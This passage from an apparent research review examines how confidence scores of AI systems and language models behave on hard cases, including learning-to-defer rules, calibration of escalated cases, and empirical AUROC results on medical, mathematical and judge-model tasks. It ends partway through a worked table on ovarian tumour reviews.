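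Overconfidence on hard cases therefore does not prove that the reasoning is faulty. According to the abstract of *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance*, rational updating on evidence could make people overconfident on difficult tasks even without random error. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) call regression to the mean the most parsimonious explanation for the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence on hard tasks goes with underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists have disputed how much such explanations account for, as in *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), a reply to Erev and colleagues.

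Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, distinguish regression caused by measurement error from regression that would remain even with perfect measurement. They regard only the second kind as a more genuine effect. It occurs when confidence really does fall less than accuracy from one kind of task to another, and it would appear again if researchers repeated the study.

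An engineer testing a system could easily mistake chance variation in its scores for bias in its confidence. Suppose a system's average confidence is 75% on each of four topics, and its true accuracy on each is also 75%. In a short test, it happens to get 80% right on two topics and 70% on the other two. If the engineer uses these results both to decide which topics are hard and to check the system's confidence, the system will seem 5 points overconfident on the hard topics and 5 points underconfident on the easy ones, although it has no bias on any of them. The engineer can avoid this by using one set of questions to rank the topics by difficulty and another to compare confidence with accuracy.

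The limits of the confidence scale have a similar effect. On a question with two possible answers, confidence can't go below 0.5, so on topics where the system is right half the time, its average confidence can be too high but not too low. Juslin and colleagues point out that, because of such limits, random errors in reported confidence are enough to produce an apparent hard-easy effect, even if the underlying judgments are unbiased.

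### Comparison with the person who gets the case

Learning to defer, the method of Madras and colleagues, also considers how well the reviewer will do. Let s now be 1 if the system escalates a case and 0 if it acts. Training tries to minimise the total, over all cases, of

(1 − s) × loss from the system's answer + s × loss from the person's answer.

Madras and colleagues prove that if the person's loss is the same on every case, learning to defer, which takes that loss into account, is equivalent to the older approach with a fixed penalty for each escalation. A fixed threshold therefore suits a reviewer who is equally accurate on every case. In their example of a reviewer who isn't, a model that looks for melanoma is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is wrong about them even more often, so the model should decide those cases itself.

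Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the ideal rule for the simplest kind of loss, which is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one. If the system has a chance p of being right about a case and the expert has a chance q, acting has an expected loss of 1 − p and escalating has an expected loss of 1 − q. The system should escalate when q is at least p. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, add a cost c for each consultation, as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system should then escalate when

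q − p > c.

The running example is this rule with c = 0.2, because an error is as bad as five reviews, and q = 1, because the reviewer never makes a mistake. The system escalates when 1 − p > 0.2, or when p is below 0.8. If the reviewer were right 90% of the time on every case, the threshold would fall to 0.7.

When the expert's chance of being right varies from case to case, the cases a system escalates are not always the ones where it is least confident. If consultation is free, the ideal rule escalates a case where the system has a 0.90 chance of being right and the expert has a 0.97 chance, but keeps one where the system's chance is 0.60 and the expert's is 0.50. A reviewer working under this rule can't infer from an escalation that the system was unsure. At the running example's c of 0.2, the system would keep both cases, because the expert's advantage in the first is only 0.07. If an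 error cost as much as 20 reviews, c would be 0.05 and the system would again escalate the first case.

The rule extends to a team of experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that the system should compare its own chance of being right with that of the best available expert and, if it escalates, pass the case to that expert. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) allow each expert to have a different cost.

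Escalating cases by comparing the system with an expert can also break calibration, which a plain threshold on the score preserves. The earlier proof for thresholds relies on the fact that, once we know a case's score, learning whether it was escalated tells us nothing more. When the expert's skill also helps decide which cases go to a person, escalation can give us information that the score doesn't.

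Suppose that a system reports a confidence of 0.7 for each of 200 scans. It is right on 50 of the 100 scans from an old scanner and 90 of the 100 from a new one, so its confidence is calibrated over all 200. The hospital's specialist trained on the old scanner and reads 90% of its scans correctly, but only 60% of those from the new one. If consulting the specialist carries no penalty, the system escalates a scan whenever the specialist's chance of being right is above 0.7. It therefore escalates the old scanner's scans and keeps the new one's. The system is right on only half of the scans it escalates, though it reported a confidence of 0.7 for each.

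With a different specialist, the score is too low instead of too high. If this one is right about 95% of the new scans and 60% of the old ones, the system escalates the new scans, and the escalated answers it scored at 0.7 are right 90% of the time. The error is 20 points in both examples. The score is too high when the specialist is strong where the system is weak, and too low when both struggle with the same cases. (A later section examines how often they do.) A score that took the scanner into account would stay accurate in both queues and lead to better decisions. In the second hospital, the system keeps the old scans because it compares the specialist's 60% with its reported 70%, but it is actually right about only 50% of them.

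### When confidence alone is enough

Few organisations know how well each reviewer does on each kind of case, but they can sometimes select cases well without this knowledge. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that selecting on p, the system's true chance of being right, gives the best possible trade-off between errors and consultations if p ranks cases in the same order as p − q, where q is the expert's chance of being right. The two orders match if the expert is equally reliable on every case, or if the expert does worse on cases the system finds harder but q always falls by less than p.

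In their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the "expert" was a second, larger model that classified the images the first model handed over. When the larger model had trained on photographs of every kind, a rule that used both models' confidence was hardly better than one that used only the first model's. They then trained the larger model on all the dog photographs but only 2% or 4% of the others. The rule that used only the first model's confidence now often sent photographs of other things to the larger model, which classified them poorly, and the rule that used both models' confidence was clearly more accurate.

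Escalating low-confidence cases also wastes reviews when nobody could do better. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to some classes of training images, which left both models close to guessing on them. The first model's low confidence on these images was justified, but passing them to the second model did not help. A rule trained to predict where the second model would help could learn not to pass them on.

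Such learned rules can also fail. When the specialist's training included 8% of the other photographs, its advantage became harder to predict, and one learned rule fitted its training data closely but did poorly on new images. If an expert's mistakes follow no pattern the system can detect, the system's best estimate of q is a constant, and the ideal rule is again a confidence threshold. A threshold is therefore a sensible default for an organisation that knows little about its reviewers.

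A threshold still helps only if the score is informative and the reviewer can improve on the model's decisions. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that passed their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. This beat passing on random decisions only when the fast model's confidence was informative. After training, one fast model was more accurate than the reasoning model. Passing on its least confident decisions worked better than passing on random ones, but the combination was never more accurate than the fast model alone.

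### What training does to the escalated cases

Learning to defer creates another problem for a reviewer who wants to use the system's own opinion. In the objective above, setting s to 1 removes the system's loss from the total, so the objective does not reward the system for answering accurately on the cases it escalates, or for judging those answers well.

Mozannar and Sontag consider it useful for a classifier to be free to do badly on cases that go to an expert. In their example, the classifier can only draw a straight boundary between two classes, and no single straight boundary works for both groups in the population. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained without regard to the expert will try to fit both groups and probably fail at both. The best joint system trains the classifier to specialise in the smaller group and sends the larger one to the expert. The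 classifier's answers on the larger group may then be poor, but the system uses the expert's answers instead.

The proposed method for training real systems is less extreme, because it still trains the system on the right answer to every case. But an engineer can give less weight to cases that the expert gets right, which encourages the system to specialise. The more the engineer reduces that weight, the less reason a reviewer has to look at the system's answer on an escalated case. A hospital that wants the system's answer as a second opinion needs to train and test the system on escalated cases too.

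The system also has to estimate the expert's chance of being right, and that estimate can be miscalibrated like any other. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this happens with the method of Mozannar and Sontag. That method treats "pass to the expert" as one more possible answer and divides a total of 1 among all the answers. If d is the share that goes to passing the case on, then in the ideal solution d = q / (1 + q), so the expert's chance is

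q = d / (1 − d).

An expert who is always right should get a share of exactly one half. If training pushes the share up to 0.6, the formula gives 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which cannot be a probability. Verma and Nalisnick tested this on 10,000 small photographs with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five kinds of object and 20% of the time on five others. On 39.4% of the photographs, the method put the expert's probability of being right above 1. After they capped these values at 1, the expected calibration error was still 7.58 percentage points, and the system still overestimated how often the expert was right.

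Verma and Nalisnick's alternative makes a separate yes-or-no prediction about each possible answer, and another about whether the expert will be right. The estimated chance that the expert is right no longer has to share a fixed total with the other answers, and it always lies between 0 and 1. This reduced the calibration error to 3.01 points. They also tried the method on images of skin lesions, using as the expert a second model that had details the system lacked, such as the patient's age. The new method predicted the expert's errors much more accurately than the old one, with no loss of overall accuracy. Both tests used a program as the expert, so they are only weak evidence that a system can predict a real doctor's mistakes.

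Experts' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of the scans without cancer in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If an expert's overall accuracy fell in the same way, a system with a 0.78 chance of being right should escalate a case in the early morning and keep an identical one in the late morning. Escalation would then depend on how tired the reviewer is, even though the system's confidence is the same both times.

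Mou and colleagues make the ideal rule depend on time and have the system estimate the expert's current performance from recent results. In simulations, this led to better decisions than ignoring time. But the system observes the expert's results only on the cases it escalates. In their design, it relies on the last observed result until it escalates again, so it could be slow to detect that a radiologist's performance has recovered after lunch.

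### When a system disagrees with itself

An escalation rule can also select cases in which a system's decision and its self-assessment disagree. Agolli describes AI agents that could use such a rule, because they keep or drop conclusions based on information that their self-assessments lack.

In Agolli's main example, an evaluator has warned an agent against each of its 1,000 conclusions. The warnings are right nine times out of ten, so 900 conclusions rest on faulty reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. The agent keeps a conclusion only if a certain internal signal is present, as it is for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the faulty ones. The self-assessment is made without access to this signal. It is positive only when a separate cue is present, such as a favourable result from an imperfect check of the reasoning.

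| Signal | Cue | Sound | Faulty | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keep | Positive |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keep | Negative |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Drop | Positive |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Drop | Negative |

The self-assessment is right when it is positive about sound reasoning or negative about faulty reasoning. That happens in 38 + 2 + 44 + 836 = 920 of the 1,000 cases. But the agent keeps 101 conclusions despite a negative self-assessment, and the reasoning is sound in 57 of them. The self-assessment is therefore wrong in 56% of these disputed cases, although it is right in 92% of all cases.

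In another 21 cases, the agent drops a conclusion although its self-assessment is positive. The two kinds of disagreement together make up 122 cases. If the agent escalated all of them, people would see 76 of the 80 cases in which its self-assessment was wrong. Under this rule, the escalated cases are the ones where self-assessments are least reliable. This is because one of the two processes must be wrong whenever they disagree, but since each is usually right, they are seldom both wrong when they agree.

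It doesn't follow that the agent should ignore its self-assessment. Agolli gives one point for keeping a sound conclusion and subtracts one for keeping a faulty one. The agent scores 95 − 45 = 50 by following its signal, but only 38 − 1 = 37 if it also drops every conclusion with a negative self-assessment. So a negative self-assessment is a bad reason to drop a conclusion that the agent would otherwise keep.

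A dispute is still a good reason to have someone check a conclusion. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 disputed ones are faulty, compared with one of the 39 undisputed ones. Suppose the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it reports to others and loses a point for each faulty one, and that each check deducts 0.2 points and is always right. Reporting the disputed conclusions unchecked scores 57 − 44 = 13, while checking them and reporting only the sound ones scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the undisputed conclusions, checking would lower the score from 37 to 30.2. The agent does best if it keeps all 140 conclusions and asks for a check on the 101 disputed ones before reporting them.

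Agolli chose these numbers to show that such a pattern is possible, and nobody has measured them in a real agent. The results assume that keeping a faulty conclusion is as bad as keeping a sound one is good, and that the self-assessment is positive whenever the estimated chance of sound reasoning is above one half. They also depend on a strong signal. Nine in ten of the conclusions are faulty, so following the signal beats dropping every conclusion only if the signal is more than nine times as common among sound conclusions as among faulty ones. In the example it is 19 times as common.

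The self-assessment must also have neither the signal nor any record of how often the agent was right to keep its conclusions. With the signal, it would put the disputed conclusions at 57 in 101, above one half, and the disagreement would disappear.

Some evidence suggests that language models contain information about their errors that is missing from their self-assessments. Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues, who trained a classifier on a model's internal activity. On one set of questions, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model itself. But the example needs a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, not whether the answer was correct, and bad reasoning sometimes leads to a true conclusion. Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured such a signal.

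A reviewer who receives a disputed conclusion also can't assume that the self-assessment is wrong. Another of Agolli's constructions has two populations of 1,000 conclusions each. In both, the self-assessment is negative about every conclusion, and the agent keeps 140 of them anyway. Of those 140, 95 are sound in one population and only 45 in the other. The pattern of disagreement is identical, so the organisation has to check some of the disputed conclusions to find out whether the agent or the self-assessment is right more often.

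## Whether confidence still separates right from wrong among hard cases

A reviewer with a long queue of hard cases would do best to start with the answers most likely to be wrong. Confidence can help identify them only if right answers in the queue still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Some loss of this separation is unavoidable, since the narrower range of confidence in the queue alone lowers the AUROC in the running example from 0.72 to 0.61. Results from experiments on language models range from no separation on hard questions to separation about as good as on easy ones. These experiments measured different kinds of confidence and defined hard cases differently.

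### Specialist medical questions

The most discouraging result comes from *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system that answers medical questions and looks things up only when it is unsure. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, first answers from memory. Its confidence is the difference between the probabilities it gives its top two options. If this margin is below a threshold, the system retrieves five documents and the model answers again. Like escalation to people, this design assumes that low confidence marks the questions where the model needs help.

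They used 500 questions from each of three sets.

| Question set | Options | Right from memory | Right when it always looks things up | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 4 | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 3 to 10 | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 10 | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence was informative on the two question sets where looking things up made little difference. It was useless on the specialist questions, where looking things up helped a lot and the best confidence threshold was one that triggered a lookup for every question.

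She and colleagues sometimes call a high AUROC good calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination, so a reviewer cannot tell from the result whether the model was overconfident on these questions. Yona and colleagues cite several studies that found only a weak correlation between calibration and discrimination, so a good score on one is a poor guide to the other.

The researchers then compared five confidence signals on 200 of the specialist questions. Three came from the probabilities of the answer options, and the fourth was the model's own rating of its certainty from 1 to 5. All four had an AUROC of about 0.39. The fifth, agreement among repeated answers to the same question, scored 0.522. Repetition did not help because the model tended to give the same wrong answer each time.

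The evidence that confidence was uninformative is much stronger than the evidence that it was higher for wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.39 would mean that wrong answers usually had higher confidence than right ones. But the model answered only about 30 of the 200 questions correctly, and with so few right answers, chance alone can move an AUROC by about 0.11 in either direction. The margin's AUROC was 0.391 on these 200 questions but 0.506 on the full 500, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

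None of the corrections tested raised the AUROC above 0.507. Two of them could not have done so: one stretched the scores without changing their order, which leaves the AUROC the same, and the other reversed the order, which turns 0.506 into 0.494. A more promising method gave more weight to the margin on questions that resembled the licensing exam, but it failed because nearly all the specialist questions looked equally unlike the exam.

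### How much of this is guessing

The model was right 14.8% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing at random among ten options. Self-assessment cannot separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so most of the right answers may have been impossible to identify.

Suppose that the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Then

k + 0.1 × (1 − k) = 0.148, so k is about 0.053.

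On this assumption, the model knew roughly 27 of the 500 answers and guessed another 47 correctly. A perfect self-assessment would rank the 27 above every wrong answer but could do no better than chance with the 47. Its AUROC would be (27 + 47/2) / 74, or 0.68, which is the ceiling for this set. The same calculation for the licensing exam, with four options and 72.2% right, gives a ceiling of 0.94. The ceiling drops by 0.26 between the two sets, and the measured AUROC dropped by 0.28. Guessing could therefore account for most of the drop, although the measured AUROC was well below the ceiling on both sets.

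Each model answered 200 questions from each set and stated its confidence. Five larger models were right on 30% to 58% of the specialist questions. By the same calculation, their ceilings lie between 0.87 and 0.96, so guessing cannot explain their results.

| Model | Licensing exam: right | Licensing exam: AUROC | Specialist: right | Specialist: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
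| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |

The first three models are better evidence that difficulty makes stated confidence less informative, because the last two models' confidence was already uninformative on the licensing exam. The first three models' AUROCs fell from above 0.8 on that exam to between 0.53 and 0.61 on the specialist questions, though each of the higher figures rests on only 10 to 26 wrong answers. A coarse confidence scale may have contributed to the drop. If a model gives most specialist questions the same rating, most pairs of answers are ties, which pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

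She and her colleagues recommend looking everything up unless someone has tested the confidence signal on that kind of question. This is easy to follow with a library, but a hospital that applied it to specialists would have to send them every specialist question.

### Confidence that falls too little

A model's confidence can also be wrong on hard questions while still being lower than on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found this in a preregistered study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy science questions and reading comprehension, but most were badly overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test.

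The puzzles also show how little a model's confidence may depend on its ability. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an average confidence of 81% on them and got 42% right. GPT-o3 had an average confidence of 82% and got 97% right. (There were only 86 puzzles.)

Researchers usually have to estimate a model's true chance of being right from its results, so Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, in which they could calculate it. A typical question states that an American man has lived to at least 25 and asks how old he will be when he dies. The model names an age and gives its confidence that the age is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability that he dies within that range.

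With a range of 20 years either side, the models' average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. With a range of one year, confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. The models were therefore underconfident when the question was easy and overconfident when it was hard, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. Random error in the reported confidence may contribute to it, but luck in the scoring cannot, because the difficulty levels come from the life tables.

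To measure the effect, the researchers defined a question's difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible answer succeeds, and fitted a line to each model's overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as the chance of success does when questions get harder, and a slope of 1 means it does not fall at all.

| On LifeEval | Reasoning models (5) | Chat models (6) |
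|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Reports that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

When a question becomes 10 points harder, the chat models' overconfidence grows by about 7 points, so their confidence falls by only about 3. The reasoning models' confidence falls by about 8. Models also differ widely within each group. The slope of overconfidence against difficulty ranges from 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence hardly changes with difficulty.

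Some models may have memorised the life tables. An AI grader found strong signs of this in 22% of all responses, and in over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers kept only responses without such signs, the slopes were 0.197 and 0.728, so memorisation does not explain the effect. But this left 45 responses from DeepSeek-R1 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, too few to say much about either model.

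A system with a threshold of 0.8 would still have escalated most of the one-year questions, because 34.2% confidence is far below it. But a reviewer who then took the 34.2% at face value would expect more than three times as many right answers as there were. Difficulty is also unusually easy to notice in LifeEval, because the width of the range is in the question. A model has no equally plain sign that a scan is hard to read.

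The rounding limits how finely confidence can rank cases. If a model reports only multiples of 5%, there are only six possible values between 0.5 and 0.8 (0.5, 0.55 and so on up to 0.75). In a queue of 600 cases, an average of 100 share each value, and the reviewer can't use confidence to order the cases within each group.

### Reading the model's internal states

A model's stated confidence may leave out information the model has. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested this with three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. Each model solved a problem and then judged whether its own solution was right. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the verdict "yes". They took a second score from a small classifier they had trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity just before the verdict.

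Problems in MATH, the harder of the two sets, are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Dividing the answers by level and by which of the three models gave them produces 15 groups of 419 to 1,298 answers. The share of wrong answers ranged from 3.7% to 74.8% across the groups. The classifier's AUROC stayed between 0.810 and 0.936, with no clear decline as the problems got harder, and it was higher than that of the model's verdict in all 15 groups. At level 5, the classifier's lead was between 0.045 and 0.154. Gulati and Wunder give no margins of error for the individual groups, but the classifier would be unlikely to lead in all 15 by chance.

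So a high error rate does not by itself stop confidence from separating right answers from wrong ones. The format probably explains part of the contrast with the specialist medical questions. MATH problems need a worked-out answer, and a guess is almost never right, so the highest achievable AUROC does not drop as problems get harder. But some very hard problems are missing from the comparison because the researchers left out solutions that hit the length limit. That removed 10.7% of the test answers for Llama 3.1 8B, and many of those solutions would never have finished.

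The classifier also needed thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, from the same model and the same kind of problem. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one set of problems and used it on the other, its AUROC fell in every case, by 0.040 to 0.270. The largest drop was for Llama's classifier, which fell from 0.865 to 0.595 on MATH after training on the easier set. The model's own verdict did better than the transferred classifier in five of six comparisons. The model's numerical precision and the length limit also differed between the two sets, so the change of problems may not be the only cause of the drop.

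*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) supports the same caution on a larger scale. The researchers collected 347,496 responses from six open reasoning models and compared more than ten ways of estimating whether each response was right. They trained the estimators on 10,000 questions from medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning, then tested them on other datasets from the same fields. The best average AUROC was 0.672. A different method had the lowest calibration error, 0.148, so an engineer would have to choose between better ranking and better calibration.

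Unfamiliarity may therefore weaken the link between confidence and correctness more than difficulty does. MATH level 5 is hard, but the classifier had been trained on thousands of similar problems. The specialist medical questions were both hard and unlike the licensing exam, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity. The distinction is useful to an organisation because it can collect labelled examples of familiar kinds of hard cases, but has none when a new kind first appears.

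*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing right and wrong attempts only among questions with the same difficulty score. Stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models, and a score that also used the model's record on similar tasks reached 0.79. Confidence therefore reflects more than a rough estimate of difficulty. But these averages include both easy and hard questions, so AUROC could be much lower on the hardest ones.

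### A failure at one diagnostic boundary

Confidence sometimes fails on one narrow kind of hard case and works on the rest. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short descriptions of patients whose memory problems came from either probable Alzheimer's disease or depression. The descriptions varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Nazzal gave each description to GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, with three different wordings of the question. There was a right answer in 108 of the 135 trials.

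The model was right in 93.5% of those trials, with an average confidence of 78.4% and an AUROC of 0.876. All seven of its errors involved patients with moderate evidence of Alzheimer's. Five came from the nine trials in which signs of depression conflicted with that evidence. The model was right in 44.4% of those nine trials, with an average confidence of 72.8%.

When the evidence moderately favoured depression and signs of Alzheimer's conflicted with it, the model was right all nine times, with an average confidence of 75.6%. A reviewer who saw only the confidence would have had almost no warning that the model did so much worse on one group of cases than the other. The one-sided pattern suggests that the model leaned towards depression when the evidence was mixed. If its confidence had merely become unreliable near the boundary between the diagnoses, both groups should have been affected.

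Even in the bad group, the model's confidence was higher when it was right (76.25%) than when it was wrong (70.0%). This is weak evidence, because it compares four trials with five, and the nine trials come from only three case descriptions. Across all the trials, which give a more reliable result, missing information lowered the model's confidence by about 5 points, while conflicting information had almost no effect. A system with this weakness would tend to escalate patients with incomplete records but fail to escalate some with contradictory records.

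GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same cases, so its AUROC, which compares confidence on right and wrong answers, is undefined. Cases that are hard enough to test one model this way can be too easy to test its successor.

### Differences between kinds of task

Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, a commercial model that grades other AI systems' answers. JEV produces a verdict and a probability for each possible verdict, with no written reasoning. When its confidence is low, the case goes to GPT-6, which is slower and 277 times as expensive.

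JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 on ordinary comparisons of two answers, where JEV was right 92.5% of the time. The AUROC was 0.73 on a harder set that required JEV to check knowledge, logic, mathematics or code, where it was right 78.6% of the time. Misleading style also lowered the AUROC, from 0.84 when a good and a bad answer were equally elaborate to 0.76 when the bad answer was more elaborate.

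The worst results came from 200 general responses that JEV had to check for false statements without any reference text. It agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, its average confidence was 0.91, and its AUROC was 0.498. Two OpenAI models did about as badly, with higher average confidence. Nearly all of these cases were hard for all three models, yet a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have let many of them through without review, and those unreviewed verdicts would be the problem for an organisation using a model for this task.

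A task that is hard for one model may be easy for another. On the set where JEV's AUROC was about 0.73, GPT-6 was right 93.1% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.907.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) measured how well one model's low confidence predicts that a second model would turn a wrong answer into a right one. This test is more demanding than checking whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because the second model must also correct the error. The prediction worked best on exam questions (MMLU) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). It was closer to chance on programming problems, math problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

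A result near chance on this test may mean only that the second model fails on the same questions. This could be true of MATH, where Gulati and Wunder identified wrong answers quite well.

### Selecting by confidence within one stream

Most of these experiments compare a hard set of questions with an easy one. An escalation threshold instead selects cases from a single stream, regardless of which set they would belong to.

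*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* gives a simple hypothetical example of how much AUROC across questions can differ from AUROC within a question. There are two questions with ten responses each. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten have a confidence of 1. Only one response to the second is right, and all ten have a confidence of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 responses but 0.5 within each question. Confidence identifies the hard question perfectly but doesn't help separate the right response to it from the wrong ones.

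Something similar could be true of the medical questions. Suppose a system receives the 500 licensing questions and the 500 specialist ones in a single stream. If every specialist question gets a lower confidence than every licensing question, the overall AUROC is about 0.85, and a threshold between the two groups would send exactly the specialist questions to a doctor. That would be an excellent choice of cases, but among them confidence would be almost no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the specialist questions instead get the same spread of confidence as the licensing ones, the overall AUROC is only about 0.62, and many specialist questions are never escalated. The AUROCs within the two sets, 0.781 for licensing and 0.506 for specialist questions, are compatible with either outcome.

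To test this directly, researchers would fix the escalation threshold in advance and give the system a stream of cases like those it will handle. The system would record an answer and a confidence for every case, and someone would establish the right answers. The researchers would then check, for the escalated cases only, whether the share of right answers in each narrow band of confidence matches the reported confidence, and they would calculate the AUROC.

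Researchers should compare that AUROC with the value that accurate confidence would produce over the escalated range, which is 0.61 in the running example. A clearly lower AUROC would show that the system's confidence doesn't fully reflect how likely its answers are to be right. If the system is right on about 65% of the escalated cases, researchers would need roughly 560 of them to measure the AUROC to within 0.05. They should also repeat the calculation for each type of case, or they may mistake a difference between types for an ability to judge individual answers.

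Zollo and colleagues compared average confidence with accuracy among rejected answers, but they did not measure the AUROC for those answers. Li and colleagues come closest to doing so. They sorted 4,850 of JEV's verdicts by confidence, and a threshold of 0.9 would have escalated 1,106 of them.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Share right | With a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 214 | 55.1% | Escalated |
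| 0.6 to 0.9 | 892 | 70.7% | Escalated |
| 0.9 and above | 3,744 | 94.7% | Accepted |

(The middle row is calculated from the published totals.) Among the escalated cases, JEV was right about 16 percentage points more often in the upper confidence band than in the lower one, a difference far too large to be chance. In both escalated bands, the share of right verdicts also falls within the band's confidence range (0.5 to 0.6 for the lower band), as expected if the confidence is roughly calibrated.

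Among the escalated cases, the two confidence bands alone give an AUROC of about 0.56. The exact confidence values would probably give a higher figure, since accuracy generally rose with confidence, but confidence still separates right from wrong much less well here than across all the verdicts. A reviewer could learn something from it, but not enough to skip the higher-confidence escalated verdicts, almost three in ten of which are wrong.

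This test has its own weaknesses. It pools three sets of cases, so some of the difference between the bands may reflect an easier mix of cases in the upper one. The escalated cases went to another model rather than a human reviewer. Some of the official answers were also wrong. When a person checked 26 factual items that both JEV and GPT-6 had been marked wrong on, the evidence contradicted the official answer in 24.

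Mathematics would be a good domain to examine next, because Gulati and Wunder have published their scores for every test answer, and anyone could calculate the AUROC below a chosen threshold. Their figures for a reviewer who can check only 5% of the answers suggest that a better ranking within that queue would not always help. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, practically all of the 223 lowest-scoring answers were wrong, so there were almost no right answers to separate out. For Gemma 3 12B on the easier problems, 39 of the classifier's 66 lowest-scoring answers were wrong, and a reviewer would still have to work out which ones.

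## Whether people also find the escalated cases harder

The reviewer in the running example never makes a mistake, so every error that reaches the queue is corrected. Real reviewers make mistakes, and they may make more of them on escalated cases, since a blurred scan is hard for anyone to read. If people and the system tend to go wrong on the same cases, reviewers will miss many of the system's errors. Their verdicts will also be weaker evidence of how often the system was right, and an organisation often has little other evidence for checking the system's confidence.

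Reviewers' mistakes can distort estimates of a system's accuracy. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right on 60% of its escalated cases, while reviewers are right on 70%. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the two agree 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the time. A manager who took the reviewers' verdicts as the truth would think the system was right 54% of the time, so a calibrated confidence of 0.6 would look slightly too high. If the reviewers instead shared enough of the system's mistakes, the two would agree more often, and the system could look more accurate than it is.

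Now suppose the reviewers are still right on 70% of the cases overall, but on 85% of those the system gets right and only 47.5% of those it gets wrong. The reviewers and the system then agree on 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.525 = 72% of the cases. The system's confidence of 0.6 now looks 12 points too low, and the manager might let it act on cases it should escalate.

### Ovarian tumours and the crossover

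The clearest evidence on whether people and AI find the same cases hard comes from *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset covers 3,652 patients with ovarian tumours from 20 centres in eight countries. Sixty-six doctors assessed the ultrasound exams, about 14 to each exam, and tissue analysis supplied the correct diagnosis. With so many readings, the researchers could compare the doctors and the AI model on the same patients at each level of the model's certainty.

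The doctors also made more errors on exams the model was less certain about, but the model's error rate rose faster than theirs as its certainty fell. The model made fewer errors than the doctors when its certainty was high and more when it was low. Referring the exams it was least certain about to doctors therefore reduced total errors, but past some point each further referral increased them.

We can see how this works in the running example by assuming that the reviewer's accuracy rises steadily from 70% on the hardest cases to 90% on the easiest.

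| Confidence | System's errors | Reviewer's errors | Total errors if the system escalates this band and all lower ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 90 | 60 | 220 |
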